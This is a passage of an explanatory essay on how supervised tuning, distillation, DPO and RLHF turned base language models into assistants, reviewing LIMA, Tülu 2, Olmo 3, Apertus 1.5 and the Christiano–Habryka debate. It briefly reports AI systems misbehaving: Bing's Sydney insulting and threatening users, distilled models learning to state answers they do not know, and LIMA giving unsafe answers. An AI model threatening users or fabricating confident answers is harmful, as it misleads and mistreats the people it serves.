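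After training on the 30 added conversations, LIMA reasonably fits the definition of an assistant used here, because it answers open-ended requests at length and can handle follow-up messages. Zhou and colleagues say it is less robust than a commercial product, since an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can lead to a poor answer. It also gave unsafe answers to about a fifth of 30 sensitive prompts, although the definition does not require refusing harmful requests.

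#### Variety, quality and quantity

Zhou and colleagues also tested which properties of the data mattered. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets of examples and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness on a six-point scale.

Training on 2,000 varied questions from Stack Exchange produced a significantly better model than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, which all answer "how to" questions. Both sets had excellent answers, so the result supports OpenAI's complaint that the requests in academic collections were too uniform, though the researchers caution that the two sites differ in other ways. Removing the quality filters from the Stack Exchange data lowered the model's grade by about half a point.

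More data of the same kind did not help, even when the researchers used up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples. OpenAI saw a similar plateau when it tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data, but that model stopped improving at a much lower level of performance.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain LIMA's success with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for tuning. OpenAI had described its tuning of GPT-3 in much the same way.

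The hypothesis would also explain why Flan-T5 wrote so much better after further training on Alpaca's answers, since the model would already have had the ability to write.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls the idea a dominant perspective. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) supports it with evidence from inside the models. The researchers examined seven pairs of base and tuned models, and in every base model they found a pattern of internal activity linked to explaining things by analogy. But the pattern had little influence on what some of the base models wrote. It was inert in Gemma 2, partly active in Llama 3.1 and already working in Qwen 2.5. Tuning may therefore change some base models' behavior more than others', even when the ability is present in all of them.

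#### Style is easier to teach than mathematics

The hypothesis holds less well for tasks that require reasoning. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, programming, instruction following and multi-step questions. Scores kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly as a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$. If $b$ were 5, for example, ten times as much data would multiply the score by $10^{1/5} \approx 1.6$.

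To find out what the models were learning, the researchers had GPT-4o classify their mistakes on mathematics and multi-step questions. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples. Reasoning mistakes continued to decline with more data, and they tracked the total number of mistakes more closely.

Raghavendra and colleagues then tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. They tested both on new grade-school mathematics problems. They also had GPT-4o choose the better of the two models' answers, using LIMA's judging prompt.

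| | Tuned on LIMA | Tuned on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Preferred by the judge | 84.4% | 0.24% |

The judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong 85% of the time, presumably because it answered like a chatbot. This is a serious problem for evidence based on win rates, because a person who asks for help with a calculation needs the right answer, and a model that usually gets it wrong is a poor assistant even if it wins the comparison. On questions that needed several steps, however, the judge preferred the specialized model 57% of the time and the LIMA model 20%.

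*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes a different test, in which tuning could change only the model's last layer, which turns its internal activity into probabilities for the next token. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced a measure of toxic output from 0.77 to zero. It raised the share of truthful and informative answers on a test of common misconceptions from 34% to 66%, but raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics only from 3.7% to 14.0%. The fully tuned model still scored higher on both the misconceptions and mathematics tests, so the researchers conclude that tuning does more than make superficial changes.

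#### Measuring how much a model needs to be told

Part of the dispute comes from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "ability". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity one can at least estimate, the length of the shortest program that makes a model good at a task:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

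Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, $\theta$ is the base model's parameters, and $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use the model. The program might contain a prompt, training examples or adjustments to the parameters. In this version, the hypothesis is that many tasks that are complex without a pretrained model need only a short program with one.

No general method can find the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short programs that work, which gives an upper limit on the shortest one's length. To keep these programs short, they used the model to compress any text the programs contain. A token to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. If we assume that LLaMA needs an average of 2 bits per token, LIMA's 750,000 tokens would take about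 190 kilobytes.

The programs could be very short. Without one, the three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on grade-school mathematics. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it only to 78.4%, and even the longest programs barely improved on that.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, meaning all the tuning that follows pretraining. The 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its best score in mathematics before post-training, but programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference afterward. The researchers take this as a precise sense in which post-training brings out what a model learned in pretraining.

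Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score in mathematics from 58.4% to 82.8%, which is harder to describe as bringing out an existing ability. The post-training data included training problems for the same test, which may explain some of the rise.

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Raghavendra and colleagues take the hypothesis to mean that scores should stop rising after a few examples, which they show is false. Vergara-Browne and colleagues claim only that a little information produces most of the improvement. Their version is easier to defend, partly because they set no maximum program length or minimum score. They also tested mathematics, translation and instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, so their results apply only indirectly to requests for advice or a story.

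The weaker version is enough to explain how FLAN could have had abilities it did not use, but it doesn't imply that 1,000 examples are enough to make a good assistant for every purpose. Experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) suggest that a little supervised training teaches the form of an answer and reinforcement learning improves the reasoning.

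### The same tuning data on different base models

If pretraining supplies most of an assistant's abilities, FLAN and T0 may have failed because of their base models. Wang and colleagues show that the base model can matter a lot. They tuned four models of almost the same size on the same data mixture, which included Flan V2, Open Assistant and ShareGPT, and compared the tuned models with text-davinci-003.

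| Base model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 300 billion | 23.5% | 34.8 |
| OPT | 6.7 billion | 180 billion | 25.9% | 32.6 |
| LLaMA | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 48.6% | 44.8 |
| LLaMA-2 | 6.7 billion | 2 trillion | 57.3% | 49.2 |

The difference between Pythia and LLaMA-2 corresponds to about 256 Elo points. Replacing Alpaca's answers with GPT-4's added about 277 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, so changing the answers had an effect similar to changing the base model. The amount of pretraining text probably explains much of the difference between base models, but not all of it, since OPT did slightly better than Pythia with less text.

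OpenAI's models allow a rougher comparison. The company used FeedME for both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, but it built the first on the original GPT-3 and the second on code-davinci-002, a newer model trained on ordinary text and billions of lines of source code. In tests on 21 datasets, Ye, Chen and colleagues found that text-davinci-001 was weaker than the later models on most tasks. The demonstrations and rated answers may also have changed between the two models, so the base model may not explain the whole difference.

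These results could help explain why T0, which had only 11 billion parameters, did not produce an assistant. They explain less about FLAN, whose base model, LaMDA-PT, had 137 billion parameters, not far below GPT-3's 175 billion. LaMDA-PT could still have been weaker than GPT-3 in other ways. But GPT-3-FLAN, which used GPT-3 itself as its base, also did worse than OpenAI's supervised baseline.

A weak base model with suitable data can also do better than a stronger one with academic data. Pythia won 23.5% of its comparisons after training on the mixture. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which is larger and saw over three times as much pretraining text, won 3.2% after training on Flan V2 alone. T0's base model was probably not the main obstacle to better writing either, because Flan-Alpaca also used an 11-billion-parameter T5.

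Raghavendra and colleagues found that stronger base models performed better at every amount of tuning data and that larger models gained more from additional examples, so LIMA's result may depend on LLaMA. But GPT-3 gave satisfying answers to 31% of user-style instructions after training on only the 175 Self-Instruct seed tasks, so a base model from 2020 could also learn a good deal from very few examples. Nobody has published a test of LIMA's data on LaMDA-PT or the original GPT-3.

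### Answers copied from RLHF models

The best supervised models in Wang and colleagues' comparison are imperfect evidence that supervised training alone can make an assistant, because the answers in the ShareGPT, GPT4-Alpaca and Alpaca datasets came largely from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI had already done the reinforcement learning behind the ShareGPT answers, although a developer who tuned a model on them could reasonably say that the tuning itself involved none.

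This is distillation, the training of one model on answers written by another. If $p_T$ is the teacher's distribution of answers to a prompt, the student's average supervised loss on them is

$$\overline{-\ln p_\theta(y \mid x)} = H(p_T) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The first term, the entropy of the teacher's answers, does not depend on the student. Training can therefore lower the loss only by reducing the KL divergence, which makes the student's answers more like the teacher's. If PPO has taught the teacher to explain its reasoning or ask for missing details, the student learns to do the same. The student is trained without rewards or human rankings, but both have shaped the text it imitates.

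Much of the evidence that better answers can turn an academic model into an assistant relies on answers from models trained with reinforcement learning. Flan-Alpaca learned from text-davinci-003, and FastChat-T5 learned from ChatGPT. These experiments still show that a model can learn an assistant's behavior by supervised training, given suitable answers, but they don't show whether anyone could have obtained such answers in 2021 without reinforcement learning.

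Distillation can also teach a model to make things up, John Schulman of OpenAI argued, as The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open-source models* reports. Suppose a training example asks for the title of the film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo". A model that already knows the film learns to use its knowledge, but one that doesn't may learn to state an answer whether or not it knows one. A small model trained on the answers of a much larger one probably sees thousands of examples whose answers it doesn't know. Schulman saw reinforcement learning as one way to correct this.

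### Whether people wrote the "human" answers

Testing supervised training without distillation requires training data whose answers were not written by an RLHF model. LIMA and Open Assistant are the best-known candidates, and both produced fairly capable assistants. LLaMA fine-tuned on Open Assistant had a win rate of 58.1%, not far below its win rates with datasets that GPT-4 and ChatGPT helped to write.

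ChatGPT may have written some of the Open Assistant messages credited to people. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) describe how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote and ranked messages through a website. The full dataset has 161,443 messages, of which the project marks 8,576 as synthetic. The other 152,867 came from human contributors' accounts, but ChatGPT was already popular at the time. Contributors also earned points and leaderboard places, which gave them a reason to work quickly.

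The organizers told contributors not to paste in ChatGPT's answers and banned people they caught doing so. They also searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model" and deleted the messages that contained them. This search would catch careless copying but not a lightly edited answer. Köpf and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have used automated tools.

Studies have found that many paid workers use language models for writing tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarize texts. From keystrokes and a program that detects model-written text, the researchers estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the figure at about 30% in a later experiment. Asking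 workers not to use language models and blocking copy and paste cut that by about half.

Open Assistant's contributors were unpaid, and many were open-source AI enthusiasts, so they could have copied answers at a much lower rate. But even a small share of copied answers might matter, as a small share of Open Assistant examples did when Wang and colleagues mixed them with academic data.

LIMA's answers are more trustworthy. Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 themselves, and most of the others came from established websites where readers had voted for them or editors had reviewed them. A few could have been written with ChatGPT's help after November 2022, though probably not enough to explain the result. ChatGPT may also have influenced LIMA indirectly, because the researchers chose and wrote answers in the style of a helpful AI assistant when such assistants were already widely used.

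But people could devise that style without ChatGPT. Anthropic's researchers wrote their sample conversations in 2021, and OpenAI's labelers wrote the demonstrations for its supervised baseline before ChatGPT existed. Judges preferred that baseline to GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt, although OpenAI had chosen the version they saw partly by using a reward model.

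## What did reinforcement learning add?

Judges preferred InstructGPT to the supervised baseline 73% of the time, but OpenAI's reinforcement learning step added both a new kind of data (the labelers' comparisons) and a new algorithm (PPO). Other methods can use comparisons without PPO, so we can partly separate the effects of the data and the algorithm.

### What a judgment can teach that a written answer can't

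Supervised fine-tuning can only make a supplied answer more probable, while reinforcement learning makes the model's own answer $y$ more or less probable, depending on its score. In the simplest version, each update moves the parameters in the direction

$$\big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\phi \ln p_\phi(y \mid x)$$

$R(x,y)$ is the reward, $b(x)$ is the reward expected for prompt $x$, and $\nabla_\phi \ln p_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the change to the parameters that raises the probability of $y$ fastest. In supervised fine-tuning, the factor in front of $\nabla_\phi \ln p_\phi(y \mid x)$ is always 1.

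Suppose the model writes four answers, A, B, C and D, which score 2.0, 1.0, 1.5 and −0.5, and we use their average score, 1.0, as $b(x)$. Subtracting it from each score gives factors of 1.0, 0, 0.5 and −1.5, so the strongest push is against D, the worst answer.

Reinforcement learning also gives the model practice with its own mistakes. In supervised fine-tuning, the model always predicts the next token in text that someone else wrote, but when it answers a user, it has to continue from what it has already written. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake that appears in no demonstration. Over 200 tokens, the chance of at least one such mistake is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%, and the model has seen no examples of how to recover.

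Judgments are also usually cheaper to collect than demonstrations. Many people who couldn't write a good sonnet can tell which of two is better. OpenAI's labelers ranked answers to more than twice as many prompts as they wrote demonstrations for. Chatbot users now give some of this feedback for free, for example by complaining about an answer. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) extracted 186,000 examples of such feedback from real conversations and used them to train a reward model without any paired comparisons. The model matched or outperformed conventional reward models, and it improved with feedback from more users.

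### Picking the best of several answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ selection, which requires no further training. The language model writes $n$ answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. On average, that answer scores higher than a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of what the language model would write, which is 80% for four answers and about 94% for sixteen.

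Selection can only find answers that the model already writes some of the time. If the model writes a good answer with probability $p$, the chance of getting at least one in $n$ attempts is at most $np$. A model that writes a good letter once in 1,000 attempts would therefore produce one in at most 1.6% of sets of 16 attempts.

Best-of-n takes $n$ times as much compute to write each answer. Training the model on the selected answers avoids this, because the model learns to write similar ones on the first attempt. FeedME, the method used to train text-davinci-002, worked in much the same way, so that model gained some of the benefit of human judgments without PPO.

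### Direct preference optimization

In 2023, researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It starts from the same goal as PPO, a high reward with a penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $p_0$. If we leave out OpenAI's extra term for ordinary text, the best possible model has a known formula:

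$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The number $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The reward model's loss uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels out. Substituting the formula into that loss gives the DPO loss:

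$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\phi) = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{p_\phi(y^{+} \mid x)}{p_0(y^{+} \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{p_\phi(y^{-} \mid x)}{p_0(y^{-} \mid x)}\right)$$

As before, $y^{+}$ is the preferred answer and $y^{-}$ the rejected one. When training starts, both ratios are 1, so the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training multiplies the probability of the preferred answer by $e^2$ (about 7) and divides that of the rejected one by $e^3$ (about 20). The expression in brackets is then $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$, and the loss falls to 0.47.

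The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can lower it even if both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further.

#### Copying good answers or contrasting them with bad ones

An experiment in *Olmo 3* shows the value of the rejected answers. The Allen Institute's team started with a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning. Further supervised training on answers written by a 32-billion-parameter model lowered the average to 64.5. The team then paired each answer with one from a much weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model and used DPO, and the average rose to 72.9.

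The good answers were the same both times, so the contrast with bad answers must have made the difference. The team suspects that copying the good answers didn't help because they were no better than those the model had already trained on. DPO also increased the share of competition mathematics problems the model could solve within 32 attempts, so it did more than make the model consistent on problems it could already solve. These results come from benchmarks, though, not open-ended requests.

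#### Training on the model's own answers

Ordinary DPO, which is offline, trains on a fixed set of answers, often from other models. In online DPO, the model being trained writes several answers to each prompt, a judge scores them, and the model trains on the best and the worst.

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) compared offline and online DPO in *Apertus 1.5*. Apertus is a family of models that Swiss public research institutions publish with the training data and code. Starting from the same supervised 8-billion-parameter model, they measured how well each method taught it to follow precise instructions, such as a word limit. The model scored 80.2 on the IFEval test before this training, 80.0 after offline DPO and 86.1 after online DPO. Reinforcement learning with a program that checks the constraints reached 85.8, so the judge in online DPO, which simply scored helpfulness, worked as well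 as an exact check.

This suggests that training on the model's own answers matters, although the comparison isn't perfectly controlled because the offline and online versions used different judges and settings. Online DPO failed when the team applied it directly to the 70-billion-parameter model, whose answers became short and brittle. The team fixed this with offline DPO, then continued with online DPO.

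### Tülu 2 before and after DPO

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, measured what preference training adds to an otherwise unchanged model. They tuned LLaMA-2 models of three sizes on 326,154 examples to make Tülu 2. Almost a third of the examples came from the Flan Collection, and most of the rest had answers written by OpenAI's models. They then applied DPO to each model, using pairs of answers that GPT-4 had judged. The version of AlpacaEval they used again compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003.

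| Model | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | MMLU | Grade-school mathematics | BIG-Bench Hard | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, supervised only | 73.9 | 50.4 | 34.0 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| 7 billion, with DPO | 85.1 | 50.7 | 34.5 | 45.5 | 44.5 |
| 13 billion, supervised only | 78.9 | 55.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 53.2 |
| 13 billion, with DPO | 89.5 | 55.3 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 39.7 |
| 70 billion, supervised only | 86.6 | 67.3 | 73.0 | 68.4 | 53.6 |
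| 70 billion, with DPO | 95.1 | 67.8 | 71.5 | 66.0 | 35.8 |

DPO raised every win rate by 8 to 11 points but hardly changed the exam scores. Academic data, by contrast, raises exam scores and lowers win rates. After DPO, scores fell sharply only on TydiQA, which has questions in several languages and grades answers by how much their words overlap with a reference. Wordier answers lose points even when they are right, but the models may also have become worse at languages other than English.

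GPT-4 judged both the training pairs and the test, so the models may partly have learned GPT-4's preferences. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to another set of open-ended prompts, DPO improved the two larger models but did not change the smallest model's score of 6.3 out of 10. The smallest model's AlpacaEval answers also became about 15% longer.

The supervised models had already beaten text-davinci-003 in 74% to 87% of comparisons, so Ivison and colleagues' results show that preference training improved models that were already assistants.

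### Scores after each stage in newer models

Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 went through the same kinds of training, but the Olmo team used DPO before reinforcement learning and the Apertus team used it after. Each row of the table adds a stage to the model in the row above. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems.

| Model and stage | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | MMLU | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
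| Olmo 3, 7 billion: supervised | 21.8 | 67.1 | 65.1 | 81.7 |
| + DPO | 43.3 | 69.1 | 79.6 | 82.0 |
| + reinforcement learning | 40.9 | 69.1 | 87.3 | 85.6 |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion: supervised | 42.2 | 79.0 | 74.4 | 87.7 |
| + DPO | 69.7 | 81.9 | 86.6 | 87.3 |
| + reinforcement learning | 59.8 | 80.9 | 93.4 | 88.8 |
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion: supervised | 20.0 | 65.8 | 35.2 | 80.2 |
| + reinforcement learning | 20.6 | 66.6 | 39.7 | 85.8 |
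| + DPO | 32.7 | 70.7 | 44.6 | 89.6 |
| + training on written criticism | 42.7 | 70.6 | 41.4 | 90.0 |
| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion: supervised | 22.6 | 75.1 | 38.0 | 83.5 |
| + reinforcement learning | 25.9 | 72.0 | 45.8 | 90.8 |
| + DPO | 59.4 | 77.2 | 52.8 | 89.8 |

The two families' win rates aren't comparable, because the teams ran the test differently. Within each family, though, the big gain on open-ended requests comes from DPO, whether as the second stage or the third. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model gained another ten points from a short final stage, in which a judge model wrote comments on how an answer could better follow the project's published principles.

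Longer answers explain some of the gain for the largest Apertus model, whose average answer grew from 253 to 495 tokens. They are a less likely explanation for Olmo's gain, because its team used length-corrected win rates and limited the difference in length between preferred and rejected answers in its chat data to 100 tokens.

When the results are converted to Elo points, DPO added about 120 to 190 points for the Tülu 2 models, 175 and 200 for the Olmo models, and 110 and 250 for the Apertus models. PPO gave InstructGPT about 176 points over its supervised baseline. These gains are similar in size, though the judges and opponents differed too much for a close comparison. Much of what people credit to reinforcement learning in InstructGPT may therefore have come from the preference data. A firmer conclusion would require training the same model with PPO and with DPO on the same preference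 pairs.

In these later projects, models rather than people judged most of the pairs, and for some of Olmo's the team assumed that the larger model's answer was better. Those models had themselves learned from human feedback, so the projects don't show that a developer in 2021 could have done without such feedback.

Changing the supervised data can matter just as much. The Olmo team tested this on the older OLMo 2, where a baseline mixture of 100,000 supervised examples gave a win rate of 5.8%. Adding FLAN raised the score on BIG-Bench Hard from 29.5 to 35.0 but left the win rate at 5.8%. Adding WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, raised the win rate to 19.2%, a gain of about 235 Elo points without any preference training.

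### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

These newer models mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards instead of RLHF. A program decides the reward, so this method needs no human preferences or reward model. For the Apertus models, the program compared a mathematical answer with the stored solution, ran code against test cases, or checked whether a text met a constraint.

This kind of training explains much of the progress in reasoning models since 2024. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model solved 23.3% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition after DPO and 57.9% after reinforcement learning. But it does little to explain why ChatGPT was a better assistant than FLAN in 2022, since InstructGPT's rewards were based on human rankings.

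Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also did little for open-ended requests. It raised the Apertus models' win rates by only 0.6 and 3.3 points. Both Olmo models did worse after this stage, even though their training also included chat prompts scored by a model judge. In a separate Olmo experiment, training only on precise instructions raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores, while the mixed training kept both high.

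FLAN's datasets are full of checkable answers, so Google could have rewarded the model for each correct label instead of having it copy the label. The Apertus results suggest that this would have improved benchmark scores without producing an assistant. Reinforcement learning would have helped produce one only if the reward reflected what users want.

### The dispute over RLHF and ChatGPT

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and led its language model team. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, he answered critics who thought this work had sped up dangerous AI progress (Christiano, 2023, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*). He argued in part that RLHF mattered little commercially at that point because "imitation learning works nearly as well".

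Oliver Habryka objected in the comments that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

Christiano replied that the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 was real but modest in the direct comparisons he had seen. He considered three other things much more important:

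- OpenAI trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users, whereas it had built the earlier models for developers.
- Many more people could easily try it.
- The public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or how good GPT-3 already was.

He thought the effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had used supervised learning on good dialogues.

Habryka is wrong that there was only one difference, since ChatGPT also had a newer base model, supervised training and conversational data. But Christiano's comparison of text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 doesn't test what supervised training could do without human judgments, because text-davinci-002 had already learned from answers that labelers rated highly. The gap between the two models mainly reflects what PPO added beyond copying those answers. That gap is modest, which fits the evidence from DPO that training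 on comparisons between answers is valuable even without PPO.

In the same exchange, Habryka argued that good supervised data would have been much harder to produce. He also argued that RLHF made it easier to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things, which he saw as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano answered that supervised data gives finer control over what a model does, and that the earlier chatbots failed mainly because their base models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

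Habryka later pointed to Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023, which insulted and threatened some users. Relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney on chat transcripts without RLHF, he took it as a sign that supervised training doesn't produce a viable product. Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself a lot and text-davinci-002 and LaMDA, which also had no RLHF, didn't.

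One commenter suggested a middle position, that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but does more to prevent bad ones. This is plausible, because reinforcement learning can directly make a bad answer less likely. If so, a company might refuse to release the supervised model even if users liked most of its answers almost as much as the RLHF model's. Win rates can't settle this, because a slightly dull answer and a threatening one each count as one loss.

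Users also disagreed about the size of the difference. A commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year saw the big improvement between the base model and text-davinci-002. Another had been unimpressed by text-davinci-002 in small Turing tests, but tried ChatGPT the day it came out and found it much better at dialogue. Christiano later added a footnote saying he still thought RLHF was great, but that people overestimated its practical effect compared with the alternatives.

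Christiano has good reason to say that RLHF was not the main reason for ChatGPT's popularity. His claim that imitation worked nearly as well is harder to reconcile with InstructGPT's clear lead over the supervised baseline. LIMA's results suggest that better demonstrations could have narrowed that gap, but nobody has shown that they could have closed it.

### Longpre's three components

In a Twitter thread four weeks after announcing the Flan Collection, Shayne Longpre (2023) described OpenAI's method as instruction tuning plus two additions: human feedback and open-ended, creative prompts. He wrote that more than 95% of the public instruction collections consisted of traditional academic tasks with short answers.

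In a thread, Longpre questioned whether human feedback deserved most of the credit it was getting, and whether developers would need it at all if they had more public examples of open-ended requests with answers. Longpre called for researchers to measure each component separately, and also guessed that ChatGPT had benefited from training on dialogue, but noted that OpenAI had published no details.

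Later experiments give a partial answer. LIMA and Open Assistant show that training on open-ended examples can produce an assistant without a preference stage, and Tülu 2 and Olmo 3 show that training on preference comparisons then improves it considerably. But Longpre's second component combines the requests with their answers. The answers should be a separate component, because replacing Alpaca's answers while keeping its requests nearly tripled the win rate.

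### The missing experiment

The clearest test of whether an assistant needs to be trained on human-written answers would be to apply RLHF to a FLAN or T0 model using real users' requests and no such answers. In early 2022, OpenAI had GPT-3-FLAN, 31,144 customer prompts and a team of labelers, so it could have started PPO from GPT-3-FLAN instead of from a model trained on human-written answers, but it published no such result. If a model trained this way had matched InstructGPT, this would have shown that FLAN lacked only users' requests and people's judgments of its answers.

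The experiment could fail because reinforcement learning needs some good answers to reward. In the simplified calculation used earlier, a model whose answers average 31 tokens writes more than 200 tokens about 0.14% of the time. InstructGPT wrote 256,000 answers during PPO. At that starting rate, a FLAN-like model would have written only about 360 long ones. It might still have learned to write long answers gradually, if the reward model had first favored two sentences over one and then a paragraph over two sentences. OpenAI also trained its reward model on answers from models that had learned from demonstrations, so a clean test would need new rankings of GPT-3-FLAN's answers.

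Some studies use parts of this design. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on real users' conversations. The best version had a length-controlled win rate of 77.9% on AlpacaEval, but the researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant.

The Olmo 3 team applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning. The model's midtraining data included FLAN, but also other instruction data and written-out reasoning. The team wanted to study how pretraining data affects reinforcement learning, and used mathematics, code and precise instructions for three of its four kinds of run, so the results are better evidence about checkable tasks than about users' requests.

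Bai and colleagues trained Anthropic's 2022 assistant without collecting demonstrations. They started from a model trained to behave as if prompted with 14 sample conversations, had crowd workers talk to it and choose the better of two replies, and used those choices for RLHF. This produced a general assistant, so a large set of human-written answers was not necessary. But the sample conversations had already taught the model to reply at length and in character, whereas a FLAN model would first have had to unlearn its short answers.
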